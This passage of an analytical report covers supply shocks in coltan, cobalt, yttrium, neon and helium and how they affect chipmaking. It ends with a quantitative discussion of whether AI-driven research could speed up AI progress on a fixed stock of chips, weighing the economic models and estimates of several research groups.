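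A collapse at Rubaya on 28 January 2026 killed more than 200 people. The flow of ore paused while miners held funerals, and the price in Rwanda jumped. The government says another disaster in March killed more than 200 people, but the M23 disputes the number. By mid-March tantalum ore cost $200–210 a pound in Europe, up 90% since the start of the year and the highest price in more than two decades, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026).

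Prices had been rising since August 2025 and AI data centres were buying more capacitors, so the landslides weren't the only cause. But the sudden jumps show how much the world market depends on a mine where people dig largely by hand and no official system checks the ore.

Global Witness worries that demand from AI will make holding mines more profitable for armed groups. UN experts estimated that the M23 earned at least $800,000 a month from taxing coltan in 2024, which works out at about $6.70 per kilogram. Reuters described a percentage levy during a visit in March 2025. Under such a levy, the rebels' income per kilogram nearly doubles if the price nearly doubles, whereas a fixed tax per kilogram would not rise with the price.

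#### Peace and other sources of supply

More secure supplies from Rubaya depend on peace as well as investment. The Congolese government offered the site to US investors in February 2026, although it doesn't control the area. It estimated that restarting and expanding commercial mining there would cost $50–150 million. The US-brokered agreement of December 2025 between the DRC and Rwanda called for both countries to stop supporting armed groups. The M23 didn't sign it, and soon afterwards captured another city, Uvira, but then withdrew. The group's separate talks with the Congolese government, held in Qatar, have moved slowly.

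Buyers can also get tantalum from other countries. US imports of tantalum ore from the DRC and Rwanda have fallen to zero in the past two years. Companies in Australia recover tantalum as a by-product of lithium, so their output depends partly on the lithium market. A Chinese state-owned company bought a Brazilian mine in 2024 and plans to double the mine's capacity by 2028.

### The people who dig by hand

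Artisanal miners dig with hand tools, usually without a formal job at a mining company. Tens of thousands of them work in the rebel-held areas of the east, according to Brennan (2026), in *Amnesty*. Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about abuses at Rubaya and at a gold mine in Lomera between January 2025 and March 2026, and documented the killings of 18 miners at the two sites. Witnesses and relatives said ten were beaten to death, two were shot, and six were found dead after being abducted.

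Amnesty says in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* that M23 fighters also forced miners to work, often underground for more than a week at a time. Amnesty calls on countries and companies to stop buying coltan and gold from Rwanda until its government proves that it no longer accepts smuggled minerals.

A general boycott of central Africa would also hurt miners who have nothing to do with the M23. Apple and other technology companies have urged suppliers to avoid the region, but some of its most isolated communities depend heavily on income from tantalum. The provinces of Maniema and Tanganyika still produce ore at monitored sites. Buyers who can identify those sites could cut off the rebels and keep buying from other miners, although smuggling makes this difficult.

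The government is trying to bring artisanal cobalt miners in the south into the legal market. A state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt (EGC), buys their ore and sells it abroad. It exported 3,531 tonnes of cobalt in the first half of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *EGC Becomes DRC's Fifth-Largest Cobalt Hydroxide Exporter in H1* (2026). That was about 9% of the country's total. The authorities are also promoting designated mining zones, insurance and outside certification.

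The export restrictions could undermine this effort. The mining analyst Peter Major argues that quotas make the black market more valuable and hurt companies that follow the rules more than those that don't. His argument applies even more to the new suspension, because EGC has less reason to buy while it can't export, and miners who need cash may turn to smugglers.

### Chinese mines and American deals

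Chinese companies produce most of the DRC's copper. CMOC controls the largest mine, Tenke Fungurume, and the fourth-largest, Kisanfu. They produced 519,000 and 228,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Clowes and Zabasajja (2026), in *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends*. The second-largest, Kamoa-Kakula, produced 400,000 tonnes and is a joint venture between the Canadian company Ivanhoe and China's Zijin. Chinese state-owned companies control the third-largest, Sicomines.

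The DRC is trying to depend less on Chinese companies (*Congo pivots westward under cover of cobalt controls*, 2026). In December 2025 it signed an agreement with the United States that gives American investors preferential access to some Congolese copper, cobalt, lithium and tantalum.

Copper has begun to move under this arrangement. In January Gécamines, which owns 20% of the Tenke Fungurume mine, used its right to buy 100,000 tonnes of the mine's 2026 output for the American market (Gécamines, 2026). It presented the purchase as a way to regain national control over metal previously sold mostly by foreign companies. In April Semafor's *DR Congo miner commits more copper to US* (2026) reported that the amount pledged to the US had grown to 500,000 tonnes.

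The first 12,000 tonnes of copper reached the US critical minerals reserve in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market (2026). The United States uses that much refined copper in less than three days. But the trade shows that American buyers can get copper from a Chinese-run mine, because Gécamines, the minority owner, can choose where to sell its share. The Swiss trading company Mercuria handles the sales because Gécamines doesn't yet have a legal entity that can sell the copper itself.

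American investors are also trying to buy into the mines directly. In February 2026 Orion CMC, a group backed by the US government and an Abu Dhabi fund, agreed to buy 40% of Glencore's holdings in two copper and cobalt operations, Mutanda and Kamoto, in a deal that values the operations at about $9 billion. In October Orion's chief executive said the deal was in its final stages, according to MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026), but it had not closed. Another American company, Virtus Minerals, has bought Chemaf, a Congolese miner that ran into financial trouble while building a large cobalt mine.

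Buying a stake in a working mine doesn't add to the world's metal supply. The Orion deal could change who gets the copper, but its cobalt would be subject to the same export suspension as everyone else's. Chemaf's unfinished mine could add supply if Virtus completes it.

The United States also supports the Lobito railway, which connects the copper belt with a port on Angola's Atlantic coast. It has carried some Congolese copper since 2024 and gives miners an alternative to the long truck route to Durban. The railway could help exporters clear the cobalt stockpile faster once the Congolese government allows shipments again.

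## Judging whether a mineral shortage will stop production

Export restrictions have multiplied the prices of yttrium and cobalt, but nobody has confirmed that a chip factory stopped for lack of either. Six questions help to tell a price rise from a coming stoppage:

1. How much of the material does each product need?
2. How much of the product's cost does it account for?
3. How long will stocks last?
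4. Can the manufacturer replace the material, use less of it or recycle it?
5. Which buyers do suppliers serve first?
6. How soon can new supply arrive?

A mineral shortage stops production if a manufacturer's stocks run out before it can make up the shortfall by using less of the mineral, getting priority over other buyers or finding new supply. A high price alone stops production only if the manufacturer would lose money by paying it.

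### How long stocks last

If a manufacturer has enough stock for N months of normal use, the stock lasts:

T = N / (u − f)

Here u is current use and f is the supply still arriving, both as shares of normal use. If f is at least as large as u, the stock never runs out. If supply falls to 30% of normal use and use stays normal, a six-month stock lasts 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 months. If the manufacturer also cuts its use by 20%, the stock lasts 6 / 0.5, or 12 months.

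Japan's yttrium imports have fallen about 70% this year, which leaves them close to the 30% level in this example, but its stocks are not public. Industry estimates cited by Jacobs in late 2025 put stocks outside China at one to twelve months of use. The table assumes that imports dropped on 1 January 2026 and that Japan kept using yttrium at the normal rate.

| Stock at the start of 2026 | How long it lasts | When it runs out |
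|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 months | February 2026 |
| 6 months | 8.6 months | September 2026 |
| 12 months | 17.1 months | June 2027 |

Nine months at this inflow use up 6.3 months of stock. Japan's large chip companies were still working normally in the autumn, so the country probably either started the year with more than that or cut its use. Companies have been trying to save yttrium, but there are technical limits on how far they can cut back, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026). Imports in 2025 may also overstate normal use if companies were already stockpiling that year.

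Some firms can run out of a mineral even when the national average stock looks adequate. Jacobs reports that one trader's stock fell from 200 tonnes to 5, while others had nothing left. Makers of chip tools also can't count on being served first. According to 王, the North American coating company that turned away smaller customers kept its stock for large ones such as jet engine makers, which need yttrium for coatings that protect hot parts.

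### Why availability matters more than price

At $1,150 a kilogram, 100 grams of yttrium oxide costs $115. Exyte's figures for a new fab imply an average of $7–8 million per chipmaking tool. Even if a tool needed 10 kilograms, the oxide would cost $11,500, or about 0.15% of the tool's price. A toolmaker can afford that, but it can't deliver the tool without the parts coated in yttrium oxide.

A company can therefore lose far more from a missing material than the material costs. 王 cites a Reuters report that a large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get Chinese export licences for rare earths.

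Price matters more when the scarce part makes up much of the product's cost. Phone makers cut their sales targets when memory became expensive, although they could still buy it.

### The 2010 rare-earth dispute

China mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it cut its export quotas by about 40%, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. That September, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Shipments to Japan then largely stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo. Prices kept climbing into 2011 and later collapsed.

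There is little evidence of large production losses in Japan, but the interruption was too short to be a good test. A company with more than two months of stock could keep working through two months without any deliveries.

The aftermath is more useful for judging a long embargo. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with the Australian miner Lynas in 2011 to reduce Japan's dependence on China. According to 王, Sojitz took 14 years to import its first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Malaysian plant, in October 2025, and is still waiting for yttrium. Japan still relies on China for more than 80% of its demand for heavy rare earths, according to an analyst quoted by Global Times. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in stressing that figure, but Japan's trouble in replacing Chinese yttrium is consistent with it.

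### Neon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Neon makes up about 95% of the gas in the lasers that pattern many layers of a chip. In early 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon, and chipmakers used about 540 tonnes a year, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Both companies stopped production after Russia invaded. The price of neon in China rose tenfold in March, according to *Noble gases and the shock of war*, an article from SPIE, the international society for optics.

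Chipmakers couldn't solve the neon shortage by outbidding other buyers, because they were already the main buyers. Chip lithography uses about three-quarters of the world's neon, according to JRC's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), an assessment by the European Commission's research centre. If half the supply disappeared and chipmakers bought all the rest, they would still have only two-thirds of what they needed.

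Chipmakers could draw on stocks of neon estimated to last one to twelve months, though JRC warned that smaller companies had less. Many had enlarged their stocks after Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production*. Some had also found other suppliers. By 2022, ASML reportedly got only 20% of its neon from the region, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022).

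Lower consumption then covered much of the remaining shortfall. SPIE reports that laser makers reduced neon consumption by 25–70%, partly by changing software. If supply falls to half its normal rate, a 25% cut in consumption makes six months of stock last 24 months instead of 12, and a 50% cut makes it last indefinitely.

South Korea also had a new source nearly ready. SK Hynix began using Korean neon in April 2022, and it soon met 40% of the company's needs. SK Hynix's partners, the gas company TEMC and the steelmaker POSCO, had found a way to extract the neon with equipment POSCO already owned. They must have started work before the shortage, because April was only two months after the invasion. Recycling took longer. SK Hynix announced its neon recycling technology in April 2024, after more than a year of development, and expected to save up to $30 million a year, according to KED Global.

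A year after the invasion, SPIE described higher costs and more complicated supply chains but no loss of chip production. However, it didn't measure output, and weaker demand for chips later in 2022 could have hidden a small loss.

The neon case applies to a long embargo only if the material has many possible sources. Neon comes from the air, and any very large air separation plant can in principle be fitted to collect it. New yttrium plants are much harder to set up, and nobody has yet shown that toolmakers can cut their yttrium use by half.

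### Helium after the 2026 war on Iran

Fabs use helium to cool wafers, find leaks and carry reactive gases. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). In early 2026 Iran struck the Qatari gas complex that produces the helium and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf.

Taiwan was the most exposed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025. A chipmaker that had a six-month supply of helium and couldn't replace the Qatari share would have run out after 6.8 months, in late September.

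Early reports of the helium shortage were alarming. In March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that fabs would feel it within weeks. VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking equipment, said its production was already affected, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

Chipmakers did much better. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that Asian chipmakers had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing.

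#### How chipmakers got enough helium

Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, according to a Moody's analyst quoted in Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Even without Qatar's third of the supply, the remainder was 2.7 times what chipmakers needed, and they could afford to outbid almost every other buyer.

At Goodin's 2025 base price of $12 per cubic metre, the chip industry's helium would cost about $570 million a year. Tripling that cost would bring it to $1.7 billion, or 0.3% of 2021 chip sales of $556 billion. The real bill is higher because suppliers add surcharges and transport costs. Hutcheson reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point.

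Other users ran short of helium. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reports that a supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half as much helium as the year before, so the staff had to consider which research machines to give up. Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, also faced rationing from one of its three suppliers.

Chipmakers had prepared as well. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. Firstpost (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of stock in March. Both later accepted higher prices in long-term contracts for helium, mainly from the United States, according to TrendForce.

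#### Whether they could manage for years

CBS News reports that US helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. If that figure refers to volume, exports have grown by about 27 million cubic metres a year, more than 40% of Qatar's former output. But some of this helium comes from underground salt caverns, which suppliers will eventually have to refill.

An analyst cited by Petroni and Orru says the caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year, which is about 48 million cubic metres. That amount would replace all of Qatar's output for only nine months, but it would last three years if suppliers used it just to replace the third of their supply that chipmakers lost. Qatar expects to need at least three years to restore the gas complex fully, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

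Chipmakers could therefore probably get through a long outage in Qatar, at the expense of laboratories and other users. A second large loss would be much harder to absorb. The United States produced 81 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Without the United States and Qatar, the world would have about 46 million, slightly less than chipmakers use. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that China had already restricted helium exports to protect domestic users.

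Hutcheson had predicted the mild outcome in March. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026), he looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the year after each disaster, chip sales and the number of chips shipped averaged slightly above trend. This is good evidence against panic over a sudden accident, but weaker evidence about embargoes, because a company can rebuild a damaged plant or find another supplier, while a government that controls nearly all of a material can withhold it indefinitely.

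### How long new supply takes

A new mine takes roughly 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to studies by S&P Global and the International Energy Agency. Much of that time goes to exploration, engineering studies, permits and raising money, so a company that starts with a well-studied deposit can be faster. Several other sources can add supply even sooner than that.

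| Source of supply | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using less or recycling within a plant | Months to two years | Neon savings by laser makers, neon recycling at SK Hynix |
| Recovering a by-product at an existing plant | Nine months to three years | Neon from air separation plants at steelworks |
| Restarting a damaged plant | Depends on the damage | At least three years for Qatar's gas complex |
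| Expanding an existing refinery | Often several years | Yttrium at Lynas's Malaysian plant, planned for 2028 |
| Opening a new mine | About 16 years from discovery | Resolution Copper, which still has no construction date |

Customers also have to approve the new material. DeCarlo and Goodman estimate that this takes 3 to 18 months for a new source of laser gas. A chipmaker that tests a second supplier before it needs one can avoid most of that delay.

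Recovering minerals from waste can start quickly because the material is already out of the ground. But a plant can produce far less than its capacity, as the germanium plant in Lubumbashi did in 2025.

Recycling old products also can't keep up with fast-growing demand. Suppose manufacturers use 30% more of a metal every year and their products last five years. Even if recyclers recovered all the metal from old products, they could supply only 27% of current demand, because manufacturers used much less metal five years ago. Recycling helium or neon inside a fab works better, because the fab can reuse the gas almost immediately. Yttrium coatings are harder to recover because they gradually wear away.

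### Why companies hesitate to build

High prices can disappear quickly, as they did in the neon market. Ukraine's rare-gas exports sold for an average of $51 per cubic metre in 2014, $174 in 2015 and $67 in 2017, according to trade data in DeCarlo and Goodman. A company that decided to build a plant at the 2015 price and took two years to build it would have opened with prices 61% lower.

The gas company Linde invested $250 million in a Texas plant designed to make 40 million litres of neon a year, according to SPIE. Even at the 2015 price, a year's output would have sold for only about $7 million. Chip-grade neon may have cost more, but the plant would still have had to earn most of its money from other gases. A shortage of a by-product may therefore be very expensive for chipmakers without making a new plant worthwhile.

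A dominant producer increases the risk because it can lower the price abroad by exporting more, whether or not it means to drive out competitors. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine after the 2010 dispute, but prices then collapsed and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Any lender considering a yttrium plant today has to worry about the same outcome.

### What price floors and stockpiles can do

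A price floor moves much of this risk from the producer to a government or large buyer. If the market price P falls below the guaranteed price F, the guarantor pays the producer the difference:

payment = max(0, F − P) × quantity sold

Suppose a plant makes 400 tonnes of yttrium oxide a year and must sell it for $50 a kilogram to stay open. If the price fell to the Chinese level of about $9, guaranteeing the plant $50 would cost the guarantor about $16 million a year. The American company in 王's account was losing many times that each month. The $50 is an assumption, since the cost of new plants outside China is uncertain.

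USA Rare Earth's 15-year price floor covers four magnet metals but not yttrium, which 王 attributes to differences in demand. Cars and electric motors provide a long-term market for the magnet metals, while yttrium is expensive mainly because of the shortage outside China. Commercial buyers have good reason not to promise a high price for 15 years when a change in Chinese policy could end that shortage much sooner. If governments want the plant as insurance, they probably have to pay for it themselves.

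If a government sets a price floor too high, it pays for inefficient production, and if China keeps selling cheaply, the payments may never end. A floor also can't help during the years before the plant opens.

A stockpile can cover those years. To last T months until new supply arrives, with inflow at a share f of normal, it has to contain:

N = T × (1 − f)

If Japan's yttrium imports stayed at 30% of normal for two more years, it would need 16.8 months of stock, or about 1,800 tonnes. At the November 2026 European price, that would cost about $2.1 billion. At the January 2025 price of about $6 a kilogram, it would have cost $11 million, although such a large purchase would have raised the price. A government that buys for its stockpile after a shortage has begun also takes material away from the factories it wants to protect.

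Helium is harder to store because it gradually boils off in transit, so large reserves need suitable caverns. The US government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024, two years before the war. South Korea's government reported during the crisis that it had secured about four months' supply of chip-grade helium, according to TrendForce.

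## Calculating how far AI research can go on a fixed stock of chips

Chipmakers have so far worked around most mineral shortages, and the stock of AI chips is still growing quickly. If an embargo or delays in building chip factories stopped new chips from arriving, AI companies would still have their existing chips, and AI systems could continue to take over more of the thinking in AI research. Progress might then speed up because thinking had become abundant, or stall because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

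A software-only intelligence explosion is ever faster AI progress from AI improving its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The research group Forethought considers it plausible once AI can do all of the research, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

Today's chips could support far more thinking about AI research than happens now. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would take no more computing power to run than current systems. But the 20 million AI researchers would have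 no more chips for experiments than the company's thousands of human researchers have now.

### How research effort depends on thinking and chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard economic formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

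F is effective research effort, K is research compute (the computing capacity a company uses for experiments), and L is cognitive labour from people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so research effort F is also 1. AI then multiplies research labour by 100 while the chips stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.7, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is about −0.43, and 100^−0.43 is 0.14. The average of 1 (for the chips) and 0.14 (for the labour) is 0.57, and raising that to the power of −2.33 gives a research effort of 3.7. Even infinite labour, which would reduce the 0.14 to zero, would raise research effort only to about 5.

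| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Gain from then doubling the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 82% |
| 1 | 10 | None | 41% |
| 2.58 | 35 | None | 5% |

Before AI multiplies the labour, the elasticity hardly matters. Doubling the chips at that point adds 38% to research effort at an elasticity of 0.7 and 47% at 2.58. The difference becomes large only when labour is abundant, because chips are then the main constraint on research at 0.7 and nearly irrelevant at 2.58.

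How much a late fab slows research therefore depends on how much of the research AI already does. The world's stock of AI compute is growing about 2.6-fold this year. Suppose research compute grew at the same rate. With an elasticity of 0.7, a year without new chips would then leave research effort 56% lower than it would be with them, but with an elasticity of 2.58 it would be only 7% lower. Both figures assume that AI has already multiplied research labour by 100.

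A company with a fixed stock of chips can still get more research compute by serving fewer customers. If it uses a quarter of its chips for experiments, it could quadruple its research compute by stopping all other uses. In the example with 100 times the labour, this would raise research effort by a further factor of 3.2 at an elasticity of 0.7. The company could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the research.

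### When progress accelerates without new chips

More research effort speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe both effects with a second equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

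Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips:

L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that each one needs. So A raises L, L raises F, and F raises A. An explosion occurs if each improvement makes the next percentage gain in A come sooner. The condition depends on the elasticity:

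| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

This example assumes φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and equal weights. With an elasticity above 1, each doubling of algorithm quality eventually raises the growth rate by 15%, and progress explodes. At exactly 1, each doubling lowers it by 13%. Below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 34%.

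Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion. In their model, an elasticity below 1 therefore nearly rules out a software-only explosion.

A fixed stock of chips doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. Its size depends on the ceiling on progress and on the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

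If unlimited AI labour lifted research effort to its ceiling overnight, progress would jump and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. It would return to its original pace once the algorithms had improved by a factor of ceiling^r. The table uses r = 1.2 and converts this improvement into the time it would take at the historical rate, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months.

| Elasticity | Ceiling on research effort | Improvement before progress is back at its original pace | Time this would have taken at the historical rate |
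|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 5 | 7-fold | Almost 2 years |
| 0.83 | 32 | 64-fold | 4 years |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | About 4,100-fold | 8 years |

With r = 1.9, the improvement at an elasticity of 0.7 is 22-fold instead of 7-fold. Progress would continue after the burst, but more slowly than before it.

The exact elasticity matters even if it is below 1. At 0.7, the burst would end in less than two years, since progress would be faster than the historical rate throughout. A company that approved a new fab when the burst began would get its first chips after it ended. At 0.91, AI could improve its software so much on existing chips that the fab might hardly matter.

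### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company minimizes its costs, the formula implies:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is a researcher's wage and r is the price of compute (not the returns to research). When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies buy more of it per researcher, and the elasticity measures how much more. If wages double relative to the price of compute, research compute per researcher rises about sixfold at an elasticity of 2.58 but only 1.6-fold at 0.7.

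The regression gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, AI labour could easily make up for missing chips.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which companies need experiments close in size to their largest training runs. They replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing unless they also get more large experiments.

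The estimates conflict because calculations became much cheaper over the decade while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they were shifting towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. If it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, they were spending more on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

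#### The data behind the estimates

The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and every year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for 2024, by Josh You, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

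A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't bias the elasticity, but one that changed over time could bias both estimates, especially the frontier one. A constant ratio means that every company could always run the same number of frontier experiments, so the data contain no variation in the input that is supposed to be scarce. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of −0.10 is therefore very weak evidence that chips will be a hard limit.

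The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, unlike the other two. Even an estimate of 0.89 would still allow a huge burst of progress, because the ceiling with equal weights would be around 270 times the original research effort.

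The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Wages may also depend on the amount of compute, because more compute could push them up by making researchers more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether factories are a fair comparison

Without a reliable estimate for AI, researchers at Epoch AI used one from a 2014 study of US factories by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, they argued, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. The 7-fold improvement in the table above is consistent with this, although it depends on the assumed returns to research.

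Tom Davidson of Forethought replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A hundredfold increase in labour is far outside that range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might find these in days or weeks.

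These are good reasons to distrust 0.7 as a figure for AI research, but they don't establish a higher one. AI researchers may also need to run experiments on the same chips to find out which new ways of working are any good.

#### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Davidson's most important argument is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. The supply of experiments would then grow along with the supply of labour.

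A sceptic can answer that researchers can learn what works at the frontier only from experiments near the size of the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because companies use the efficiency gains to make their frontier models more capable.

Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which nothing could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers over the same period.

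Much depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as one at full scale, a company can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. A fixed advantage like this increases research effort but doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, however, the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips.

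The evidence so far suggests that small experiments are poorly suited to finding the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that these improvements also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues later found the same pattern in transformers, which help large training runs far more than small ones.

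In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Companies had more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. We can't tell from the historical record how many such methods exist, because few well-funded researchers were looking for them.

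#### Choosing experiments better

AI could also waste less compute by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on research decisions, such as what to try next. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Choosing experiments better can replace a lot of compute, but the gain has a limit. If one in ten experiments now leads to an improvement, even a researcher who always picked the right ones would get only as much from the same chips as today's researchers would from ten times as many.

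Davidson also argues that the manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, counting AI researchers would understate how much research labour AI can supply.

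#### How fast progress could possibly be

Davidson doubts that the ceilings are this low. An elasticity of 0.7 would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up AI software progress more than five- or sixfold on today's chips. Given everything such researchers could optimise, he considers a limit below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

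This is a judgement about systems nobody has seen, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept the low limit. He also argues that AI needs only one route to improvement that isn't limited by compute. If large experiments come to need too much compute, for example, AI researchers could work on better tools for existing models or on better training data.

Davidson and Epoch AI disagree more about the evidence than about the outcome. Both think that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) probably won't grow 100,000-fold or more in under a year without more hardware. Davidson puts the chance at 10–40%. Assuming r = 1.2 and equal weights, his range for the elasticity would still allow at least a 64-fold improvement before progress slowed to its original pace.

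### An elasticity of 1 may not be enough

Forethought describes the returns to AI research as "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1. Whether this holds depends heavily on γ, the weight of compute in research. At this elasticity, if the stock of chips is fixed, only labour's share of the research effort can grow, so the effective returns fall from r to (1−γ)r.

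Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59–75% of what AI companies spend on research. In a competitive market, that share should equal γ. If γ is about two-thirds, the effective returns are a third of r, so central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Only the top of the range for language models, an r of about 3.2, would still give effective returns just above 1.

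The weight also greatly affects the timing. Chan and colleagues model progress after full automation if neither compute nor data held research back. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months and find that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

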